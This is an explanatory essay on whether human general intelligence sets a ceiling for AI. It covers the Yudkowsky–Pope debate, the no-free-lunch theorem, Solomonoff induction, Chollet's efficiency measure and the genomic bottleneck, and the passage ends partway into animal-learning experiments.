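# Is human general intelligence a useful ceiling for AI?

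## The dispute and its terms

Human general intelligence is the capacity that lets people learn farming, algebra, aviation and software without an inborn instinct for any of them. AI researchers often use it as a reference point, asking when machines will reach "human level" and whether much lies above it. How much lies above it depends partly on how general human intelligence is. If people can learn more or less anything, machines might surpass them in speed or memory but would add little breadth. If natural selection fitted the human mind to a fairly narrow range of problems, there could be much more room above human level.

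Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in February 2023 that minds can be more general than human ones, on the Bankless podcast episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). He said that fully general minds would be as good at coding as at running, throwing or playing football, whereas some people program tolerably well but "we're not spec'd for it". A mind more general than a human one, he said, would reprogram itself a bit when it ran into something unfamiliar, and would then be as well adapted to that as to anything else. Within six weeks, Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) answered the episode point by point, including these two claims. Pope works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and is far less pessimistic about it than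 Yudkowsky.

The Foresight Institute's *singularity and the codic cortex* spells out the reasoning behind the coding example. Programming was not a common task in the ancestral environment, meaning the conditions in which natural selection shaped human learning, so a human programmer resembles a painter with no visual cortex who has to work one pixel at a time. Designers could spare an AI that handicap by building in a sense for code. The comparison is vivid but proves less than it seems to, because nearly everyone has a visual cortex and hardly anyone can paint well without years of practice. Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about how much the built-in equipment helps and how much practice can make up for its absence.

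### Networks and brains

Pope's answer rests on a comparison between brains and artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program built from many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large networks have billions of them. During training, the network receives an example, such as a stretch of text whose next word it must predict, and the training program computes an error score, the loss $L$, for its guess. The program then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and moves on to more examples. Deep learning is this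 kind of training in networks with many layers.

A network's architecture is its number of layers and the pattern of which units feed into which, and training normally doesn't change it. Large language models usually use an architecture called the transformer, which treats its input as a sequence of pieces. At each layer, a piece can draw information from other pieces, in proportions that the network computes from their content. The pieces can be fragments of text, patches of a photograph or slices of a sound recording.

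The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, does much of the work of seeing, hearing, feeling, moving and planning. Its regions mostly do different jobs. The visual cortex, at the back of the head, normally gets its main input from the eyes. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common over generations. It isn't guided by future needs, and it changes how common different genes are, including genes that influence how a brain grows and learns.

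Pope compares the two cases at three levels. The top level is the instructions that configure learning, which are the genome in a person and the training code in an AI system. The middle level is what the learner has learned so far. A person stores this mostly in the pattern of connections between neurons, and a network stores it in the weights. The bottom level is the momentary activations that apply this stored learning to the current situation. He argues that natural selection acts on the top level and barely acts on the middle one, because children do not inherit what their parents learned.

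### Pope's reply

His remarks on human generality take up only a few paragraphs of a very long post. Taken apart, they contain five premises.

1. Natural selection gave people a learning process, and biased that process towards acquiring abilities that mattered for survival in the ancestral environment. It did not install the abilities themselves.
2. The most powerful learning processes are simple and general. Researchers developed the transformer for language, and with almost no modification the same architecture can learn to recognise images, process audio and navigate game environments.
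3. Deep-learning systems improve more through scaling (a larger model, or more data) than through other changes. Scale is also, Pope thinks, probably the main architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates.
4. People may not be able to change their learning process much, but they can change their training data. Someone who meets an unfamiliar problem can read a book about it, talk to people who know it, or run experiments.
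5. Brain architecture is a loose constraint. Sensory substitution, which delivers the information of one sense through another (camera images through touch, for instance), works in people, and after the loss of a sense the brain repurposes the regions that served it.

Pope uses premises 1 and 2 to attack the inference that people today are much more specialised to ancestral problems than to modern ones because evolution found the human learning process through a search that rewarded success on ancestral problems. His counterexample is the transformer, which was found by a search that rewarded only performance on language but isn't specialised to language. This shows that the inference can fail, but it may still hold for brains, because natural selection had vastly longer than any team of engineers to add special-purpose tuning.

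Pope grants that the genome directly sets up some circuits, such as those that regulate the heartbeat and probably those that pull a hand back from a hot stove, and that it influences much else through the brain's reward signals. But he rejects the idea that modern people have ancestral minds in the wrong environment. He argues that people like ice cream because they grew up with it and their reward circuits responded to it, not because they learned to hunt gazelle and then misapplied the lesson. He sees ancestral and modern humans as two training runs of the same system on different data, so a child who grows up around computers trains on computers. The disagreement about premise 1 is therefore about how strong the bias is, which neither man quantifies.

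The dispute reflects two views of what intelligence is made of. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "complex supersystem" of interdependent, internally specialised processes, and placed the discussion within the framework of the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. If a mind is built that way, its particular specialised parts matter a great deal, and a missing sense for code is a real gap. Pope thinks powerful cognition comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data. If so, a learner with enough of the right data can develop most of the part it lacks. The 2002 paper predates modern deep learning, and Yudkowsky may not stand by all of it, but it makes the podcast claims easier to understand.

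The scaling premise concerns how much a redesign would improve an AI system. Pope lists eleven alternatives to the standard approach that researchers had tried by early 2023, including networks that can edit their own weights and learned optimisers that optimise themselves. "Mostly, these don't work very well," he writes. Those two are about as close as anyone had come to building the self-reprogramming mind of the podcast, so their poor record is relevant, but it is weak evidence because a more capable system might make better use of the same access. A commenter on the post raised a different objection, that architecture also matters a good deal and that someone whose only plan was to make a network wider would never have reached general AI.

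Another commenter on Pope's post objected to premise 4, arguing that reading ten books on a subject is not what Yudkowsky meant by reprogramming. The commenter said people can't do the human equivalent, which would be to meditate for a couple of weeks and come out as interested in coding as they now are in the side quests of a video game, or to notice a known bias in how they handle probabilities and train it away on a thousand examples. This seems right as a reading of Yudkowsky, and Pope partly concedes it. The only direct change to the learning process he can think of is drugs, which may alter something like the brain's learning rate. A mind that can change both its data and its way of learning has an option that people lack. How much that option helps depends on how much of competence comes from the data, and Pope thinks nearly all of it does. He says a transformer that handles images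 differs from one that handles language mostly because of its training data.

Yudkowsky never answered the five premises aimed at him. In the comments he called the post "kinda long", asked for its strongest point, and objected that Pope had chosen to engage with an unscripted talk for a lay audience. He did correct one misreading. He had meant that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that spring, does not get smarter each time someone runs it, whereas a person keeps learning throughout life. Pope replied that this was largely its developers' choice, that systems which learn continuously already existed, and that they were worse than people in this respect only by degree. This exchange bears only slightly on human generality.

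### What neither man disputes

Pope and Yudkowsky agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Pope says that there are possible modifications to the human brain that would make people better coders, which concedes Yudkowsky's first claim, taken literally, that people are not fully general. Yudkowsky does not think people are narrow, either. On Bankless he pointed out that they have walked on the Moon, a place nothing in their ancestry prepared them for, because parts of human intelligence exploit regularities that hold there as well as on Earth. A LessWrong wiki entry, *general intelligence*, makes both points. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb inside, but people also find it easier to learn to walk than to learn calculus.

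Neither Yudkowsky nor Pope says that AI must stop at the human level, and Yudkowsky expects it to go far beyond. Pope objects to Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence, a system that beats every human and all of human civilisation at every cognitive task, because he thinks AI could transform or endanger the world well before meeting that definition. He expects progress to be smoother than Yudkowsky does, though not necessarily slower.

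### Three meanings of "ceiling"

Asking about a ceiling makes sense even if nobody claims that machines must stop where people do, because the word covers three different ideas. Pope's premises bear more on some of them than on others.

If human general intelligence were a limit on what is possible, no system could learn to handle a wider range of problems than people can. None of the five premises supports that, and the concession about better coders contradicts it. The premises about a broad learning process and a loosely constraining brain (1, 2 and 5) show at most that people are closer to the limit, wherever it is, than Yudkowsky thinks. Pope comes closest to claiming a limit elsewhere in the post, where he argues that the learning processes able to build powerful minds under real-world conditions form a very small family, which includes the brain and current AI. He says both train a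 model of the environment mostly by prediction and add a relatively small amount of learning from reward. Even if he is right, the small size of the family does not limit what its members can learn when they are larger or have better data.

A ceiling can also be a level where progress would slow, so that machines might eventually pass human performance but find further improvement much harder from about that point on. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, a forum post, argues that AI has no reason to "stall" at the human level, because the limits that hold people back, the computing power of a brain and a mind without full access to rewrite its own instincts, are specific to people. The argument is persuasive about hardware but leaves out data, which is where the premises about scaling and training data (3 and 4) matter most. Pope notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program from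 the laboratory DeepMind, could learn the board game Go without human games to imitate because Go has a simple objective and a computer can score any number of games exactly. He thought human-written examples would be much harder to replace for open-ended work such as scientific research. He was arguing against sudden leaps and did not predict a slowdown at the human level, but if something would cause one, dependence on human examples is a likely candidate.

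Lastly, human performance can serve as the top mark of a measuring scale, as when a test counts the human score as 100 per cent. This ceiling is a limit of the test, and a system that reaches it may still improve a great deal without its score changing. A more serious problem is that a single scale may not be enough. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against ranking intelligence on any single line from less to more, and predicts that AI will combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others. Pope's example from 2023 was GPT-4, which beat most people on a range of demanding exams but could not reliably count the words in a sentence.

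Premises 1 and 4 also matter for the ruler. If selection biased human learning towards ancestral problems, a scale built from what people do well has the same bias. And if a person's abilities depend heavily on what that person has studied, the human score on a task like coding reflects schooling as much as any fixed capacity. Yudkowsky's comparison of coding with running needs a common measure for the two, and he doesn't have one. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, calls a mind more general when it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. It acknowledges that nobody knows how to count environments in a way that would make this a formal definition.

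## What it means for one learner to be more general than another

Calling one mind more general than another means comparing them across many problems, and the result depends on how much each problem counts. The simplest scheme counts every possible problem equally, but then no learner is better than any other, according to the no-free-lunch theorem. The AI researcher François Chollet used this theorem in a 2017 essay to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He wrote that an octopus specialises in the problem of being an octopus and a human in the problem of being human. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) gives a usable account of what "more general" could mean.

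### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the no free lunch theorem, which concerns search and optimisation, in 1997. The version for learning covers only examples the learner has not seen. When scores on those examples are averaged over every rule that could be generating the data, with each rule given equal weight, every learner scores the same as one that guesses at random.

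A yes-or-no rule over three bits can be written as a table with eight rows, because each bit is 0 or 1 and $2^3 = 8$. Suppose a learner has seen six rows: yes for 011 and 101, and no for 000, 001, 010 and 100. The two missing rows, 110 and 111, could each be yes or no, so four complete tables fit the known rows equally well. Most people would guess that the answer is yes whenever at least two bits are 1, and would say yes to both missing rows.

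| True answers for 110 and 111 | Number right for a guess of "yes, yes" | Number right for "no, no" | Number right for "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

A guess of "no, yes" also averages one right out of two, and so does flipping a coin.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the four completions are equally likely, and hardly anyone would bet that way. Yudkowsky points out that someone who thought all sequences of coin flips were equally likely could watch a thousand heads in a row and still offer even odds on the next flip. The theorem's average describes a world where past observations don't help predict future ones. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to show the limits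 of AI "is not a promising sign".

Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string, makes the objection more exact. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits, but fewer than $2^{N-10}$ programs shorter than $N-10$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. A rule's table of answers is also a string of bits, so almost every rule in the theorem's average is noise, with no pattern to learn. A standard compression program, by contrast, shortens a page of ordinary text by thousands of bits. A learner that prefers short descriptions loses almost nothing on the noise, because no learner can do well there, and gains a great deal on text, photographs and planetary orbits.

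One part of the theorem still applies. The six known rows fit the other completions as well as they fit "at least two bits", so a learner that beats chance must already prefer that rule. This built-in preference for some explanations of the data over others is called an inductive bias, and Chollet was right that every learner needs one. The theorem doesn't show whether a learner's bias suits a narrow or a wide range of real-world problems.

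### An ordering of predictors

Yudkowsky ranks biases using sequences of heads and tails. The lowest is a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is unbeatable if the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, but it can't learn about any other coin.

Laplace's rule of succession assumes only that the coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives

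$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half. On the 73 per cent coin, it gets close to the right answer within a couple of hundred flips, and it does the same for a 7 per cent coin. The extra breadth sacrifices little accuracy. For any sequence of a thousand flips, Laplace's rule gives at least 1/1001 of the probability that any fixed-percentage rule gives. If all thousand flips are heads, Laplace's rule gives the sequence a probability of 1/1001, whereas a rule that always gives heads a probability of one half gives it one divided by a 302-digit number.

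After the sequence HTTHTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule counts four heads and eight tails and gives the next flip a 5/14 chance of heads, or about 36 per cent. A person sees the repeating block HTT and expects heads with near certainty. More data would not fix Laplace's rule, because it ignores the order of the flips and its estimate would settle at one third. Over these twelve flips it even does slightly worse than fifty-fifty guessing, giving the whole sequence a probability of 1 in 6,435, compared with 1 in 4,096.

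Solomonoff induction, at the top of the ordering, covers every pattern that a computer program could produce. It considers all programs and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The probability of a sequence $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $U$ is the computer that runs the programs and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Suppose that a 100-bit program generates the sequence. That program keeps the sum from ever falling below $2^{-100}$, however long the sequence grows. Each time the method gives the correct next flip a probability of one half or less, the sum at least halves, so this can happen at most 100 times. The choice of $U$ matters, but only by a fixed number of bits. No real computer can run the method, because the sum covers infinitely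 many programs and no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will print something later.

The ordering suggests calling one learner more general than another if it never does much worse and does far better on some kinds of problem that the world is likely to present. This definition doesn't require every problem to count equally, and it avoids the no-free-lunch result because patternless sequences barely affect it.

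Yudkowsky's ordering also leaves many pairs unranked. A person who watches a thousand coin flips without keeping a tally will estimate the bias less accurately than Laplace's rule does, so people rank above the rule only if they are allowed to keep a written tally. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a different ranking, used by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that places a narrow AI system below people because it performs so few functions, even though it performs its one function at least as well as they do. Under Yudkowsky's ordering, the narrow system and the person would not be comparable.

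It is harder to say how far people fall short of Solomonoff induction. The binary digits of π, starting from the millionth, and the output of an ordinary random-number generator both come from short programs, but they look like coin flips to everybody. Machines probably can't close all of this gap either, since cryptographers design some generators so that no predictor with a practical amount of computing time can beat chance, and most cryptographers believe they have succeeded.

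There is no best learner among those that a computer can run. For any such predictor, a program can produce the sequence in which every flip is the one that the predictor thinks less likely, so the predictor never does better than chance. A new predictor that gives half its weight to the old one and half to this sequence never assigns less than half the old probability to anything, and it soon predicts the sequence almost perfectly. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, the same argument applies to people, and human generality cannot be a limit on what is possible. Nobody needs to predict a sequence built to defeat one particular learner, though, so the practical dispute is about whether there are useful patterns that people miss.

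Yudkowsky's coin example also bears on how much an evolved bias matters. Chollet had asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to use eight arms. Yudkowsky replied that the part of the brain that controls movement is perhaps like the rule stuck at 0.73, and would never learn. Or perhaps it is like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 0.73 but updates with each flip. Given a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, this second learner would still put the probability of heads at about 13 per cent after a thousand flips, when an unbiased Laplace learner would already be at about 7. After ten thousand flips, its estimate would be below 8 per cent. Such a learner can overcome its bias with extra practice. Yudkowsky said that which of the two describes the motor cortex is an empirical question.

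### A score for agents that act

Predictors only watch. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea to agents, which choose actions and receive rewards, and defined an agent's universal intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent is $\pi$, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description. Each extra bit of length halves the environment's weight. The agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, so it can score well overall only by learning about its environment and adapting.

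The formula makes the idea of generality precise by supplying a way to count environments, which Yudkowsky's definition lacked, but it is a poor way to measure actual agents. Nobody can compute $K$, for the same reason that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Choosing a different reference computer changes the weights, and although the change is bounded, it can be large enough to reverse the order of two agents. And because the weights fall so fast as environments get more complex, a handful of extremely simple environments account for much of the total, so an agent's score might depend more on them than on anything resembling medicine or engineering.

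Hutter also described AIXI, the agent that would get the highest possible score, which combines Solomonoff induction with choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. A commenter in a forum thread on Chollet's essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, joked that by Chollet's usage even AIXI would be "highly specialized" in the problem of being AIXI. The joke is fair because if "specialised" applies to the octopus, the human and the best conceivable agent alike, we can't use it to judge how much they differ in generality.

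Some researchers have tried to build a practical test from the same mathematics. Hector Zenil of King's College London told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that most tests are modeled on human intelligence and that his team wanted one that was not. His team defines superintelligence as perfect abstraction from data and perfect prediction wherever prediction is possible, and uses a theory of randomness to determine where it is possible. No human meets that definition, so human performance does not set the top of the scale. That is an advantage, but a test of short sequences covers only a small part of what people mean by intelligence.

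### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had much the same argument as Chollet and Yudkowsky. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are highly specialised and only feel general, and one of his examples was how poorly they play chess compared with a computer. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The news site The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

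Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it learns. But he said a general architecture could, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are both approximate Turing machines. He was impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

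Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, made the fuller case for LeCun's side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They separate two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, and the other is that people as a species can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They argue that both reasons are circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general. They answer Hassabis by arguing that people have neither universal nor general intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, they argue that finite memory, time and attention leave people able to handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

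#### Counting the possible problems

The paper makes this counting argument in words, and the numbers here are added to illustrate it. A yes/no rule over $n$ bits can be written as a table with $2^n$ rows, one for each possible input. The answer in each row can be yes or no, so there are $2^{2^n}$ rules, or 256 for three bits. To store an arbitrary rule, a learner needs one bit per row. At $n = 60$, an input smaller than an eight-by-eight grid of black and white squares, it needs $2^{60}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ bits. A trillion-parameter network that uses 16 bits for each parameter stores $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, roughly one seventy-thousandth of that. The learner couldn't generalise from a subset of the rows either, because knowing some answers of an arbitrary rule doesn't help predict the others. It would have to see every row, which would take about 37 billion years at one row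 a second.

LeCun and his colleagues are right that people can represent only a minute fraction of all possible functions, but the same is true of every physical learner. A machine with a million times the memory of a brain could store an arbitrary rule over only about twenty more input bits than the brain could, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. Because the argument rules out universality for every physical learner, it can't show that humans are narrow compared with what a machine could be.

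In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky recommended testing arguments of this sort by asking why they don't also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. The counting argument fails this test. Humans and chimpanzees can each learn only a vanishingly small fraction of possible functions, yet humans can do far more, including travel to the Moon. Almost all of the functions that neither species can learn are the patternless ones from the no-free-lunch average, and being unable to learn those is no disadvantage.

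#### What a Turing machine can learn

Hassabis's argument has a different weakness, which is that being a universal Turing machine is little evidence of intelligence. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can carry out any computation that any computer can, if someone gives it the right program. A patient person with a pencil, written instructions and endless paper is universal in this sense, and so is the chip in a washing machine if someone attaches enough memory. Universality of this kind only requires following a program, whereas learning means finding the program from examples.

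A learner that can learn anything computable given enough time may still never learn anything of interest. For example, it could try every program in order of length until one fits the data, sharing out its time among the candidates because some would run for ever. If the shortest program that fits is 100 bits long, there are up to $2^{100}$ candidates of that length, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need around 40 trillion years.

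Taken literally, the claim is also too strong, even with unlimited time and memory. Any learner that is itself a computer program has some computable sequence that it never learns to predict, like the awkward sequences above. Hassabis could fix the claim by restricting it to patterns whose programs run within some known time limit, and he may well have meant something like that in his posts on X. But the restricted claim would still assume unlimited resources, while generality in the practical sense is about what a system can learn with a realistic amount of data, time and memory. We can't determine that from the number of possible functions or the theory of computation.

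#### The cost of breadth

Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument, which doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, that breadth uses up resources. A finite budget of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat one that attempts everything. Planning problems also become intractable in the worst case, but an agent can avoid that case by restricting the situations it has to handle. They write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, and their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which owed its success to training and design choices specific to that task.

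This is sound advice about budgets, but it shows less about limits than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. Dividing energy among infinitely many tasks assumes that effort spent on one is useless for the others. When tasks share structure, learning one makes the next easier. They acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help for this reason, though it can also hurt when the tasks compete for space in the network. People who believe in broad learners and people who don't disagree about how much real-world tasks have in common. A larger energy budget can also support both depth and breadth.

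They would replace artificial general intelligence as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. Apart from the name, this is close to what most people who talk about general intelligence want. It counts only tasks that have "utility", a term they admit they have not defined, and so excludes the infinitely many useless functions that the counting argument relied on. Anyone who ranks learners by generality has to make a similar choice about which tasks count, and the ranking will depend partly on that choice.

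The paper's table of rejected definitions includes Legg and Hutter's, on the grounds that strong ability across all computable environments isn't feasible and that the definition favours ability over adaptability. The first objection confuses a measure with a goal, since a scale can rank finite agents even if none of them reaches the top. The second seems mistaken, since an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't score well without adapting.

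### Chollet's efficiency and its optimum

Measuring how fast a system learns was Chollet's idea too. In 2019, two years after the essay that Yudkowsky attacked, he defined a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Skill is the output, on this view, and intelligence is the process that produces it. A simplified version of his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over the tasks in scope of}\ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

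Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond what the system has met before. Priors are what the designer or evolution built in, and experience is the data the system has learned from. Somebody who plays a game well after ten matches is more intelligent in this sense than somebody who needed ten thousand. A program that has the winning strategy built in gets little credit for winning.

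Chollet's definition is useful in this dispute because it adjusts for what evolution gave the learner and doesn't count sheer practice as ability. It may not cover everything "intelligence" means. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the speaker who answers the questions doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one manifestation of it. More importantly for generality, the formula produces a number only for a specified scope of tasks, and a learner can be extremely efficient over a small scope. Chollet said that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but a thing can surely be more or less general, just as it can be more or less heavy.

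By a crude version of this measure, people are far ahead of current AI. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour reaches adulthood with about 200 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), whereas developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Fifty trillion would be 250,000 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because it leaves out their years of sight, sound and touch and whatever evolution gave them, and because no person learns as many subjects as one of these models does. Even so, corrections for these differences would have to be enormous to close the gap.

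In March 2026 Chollet went further and suggested that efficiency has a maximum, and that smart humans are close to it but "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet". In posts quoted in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, he described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. Machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

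If he is right, progress in intelligence proper would slow down near human performance. Such bounds certainly exist. No learner can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion also quotes, think that many real tasks are more like calling the coin than playing chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, because the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves. The blog's own example is that AI will get better than the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics, but perhaps never much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to eat lunch.

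But a limit on how well a learner can do each task doesn't limit the range of tasks it can do well. A person might extract nearly all the available information from an election campaign and none from the digits of π. The passages of Chollet's posts that Noahpinion quotes also include no measurement of how far people are from the optimum. Solomonoff induction is the natural candidate for that optimum, but nobody can compute how well it would do on most real problems, so Chollet's "pretty damn spherical" is an impression for now.

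In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell attacks both halves of the claim, most forcefully when he discusses working memory. He argues that a notebook can store 500 variables, but a person still has to think about them roughly seven at a time and will miss any pattern that exists only in all of them together. His example is the shape of a protein, which depends on thousands of components that all affect one another. People with supercomputers and notebooks worked on that problem for decades before AlphaFold.

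Towell is right that storing information differs from considering it all at once, but he overstates what follows from this. For example, there might be 500 switches and a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of eight particular switches are up. Looking at any seven switches reveals nothing about the lamp, and there are about $9 \times 10^{16}$ groups of eight to try. A person with a notebook can still find the right group. Each observation of the switches and the lamp gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and somewhat more than 500 observations are normally enough to solve for the eight by school algebra, working with two equations at a time. External tools therefore give people methods as well as storage, and a good method can let them find a pattern that involves more things than they can consider at once.

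A shortcut has to exist, though, and someone has to find it. Nobody found a comparable one for proteins, and the eventual solution was AlphaFold, a trained network whose workings nobody can follow by hand. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is one of the external tools people have built, but that would make his claim true by definition, since people who are allowed to use any AI system as a tool can't fall behind AI.

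Towell also objects that the ball is round only in the directions that evolution tested. He thinks the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees this, but it doesn't, because the theorem averages over all possible problems and doesn't address how ancestral problems differ from modern ones. His underlying point is still good, because an optimum is always relative to some distribution of problems. A learner that natural selection tuned to one distribution could be close to optimal there and well short of it elsewhere. How far short depends on what selection built into human learning and how firmly.

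## What evolution built into human learning

Natural selection can build into a brain only what fits in the genome, and the human genome is tiny compared with the brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, for the entire body. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a chatroom conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky supposed that 90 per cent of the genome is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires up neurons. That leaves 7.5 megabytes for a brain with about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), or one bit for every 1.7 million synapses.

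Both percentages are guesses. Yudkowsky had earlier concluded, in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, that mammals could maintain at most 100 million meaningful base pairs, or 25 megabytes, based on the rate at which mutation corrupts DNA and selection repairs it. A computer simulation did not support this limit, apparently because animals with many harmful mutations are the most likely to die, so a single death can remove several mutations. The true figure could be well above 7.5 megabytes, but even the whole genome is too small to list the brain's connections.

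The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculates that picking out one target among $10^{11}$ neurons takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so a list of $10^{14}$ connections would take $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome has ample room for the full wiring diagram. Zador calls the human shortfall the "genomic bottleneck". Because of it, human genes have to specify rules, such as which types of cell connect, how connections change with use and what triggers a feeling of reward. Even a very short rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can wire up a grid of any number of neurons.

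Short rules can also encode specific skills. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 parameters, acted as its genome. It took binary labels for two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to its weights, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the process. The final rebuilt network recognised 94 per cent of digits without further training, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 98 per cent for an ordinary trained network.

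The head start had limits. On a harder task with colour photographs, networks that began this way learned no faster afterwards than networks that began with random weights. A network started from the digit genome learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than a random one, as if it first had to unlearn digits. The compression was also only about 300-fold, far less than the brain's, and the researchers used gradient descent instead of evolution's mutation and selection. Even so, the experiment shows that a small genome doesn't rule out detailed instincts.

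We therefore can't tell from the size of the budget whether Yudkowsky or Pope is right. A commenter on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* imagined the 7.5 megabytes as learning algorithms, network layouts, reward functions and a few reflexes, much like the code of an AI project. The commenter also described the rival view, in which the genome builds separate algorithms for intuitive physics, biology and social relations, each with some learning inside it. At forty characters a line, 7.5 megabytes is nearly 190,000 lines of code, which seems enough for either. Zador's position falls between the two. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate, but he thinks the bottleneck favours generic wiring rules and notes that people spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

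### Lessons that come easily

Evidence about what selection built in comes from experiments in which animals readily learn one lesson but fail to learn another that looks just as simple. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. They then made some of the rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. When they tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but drank the water accompanied by the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

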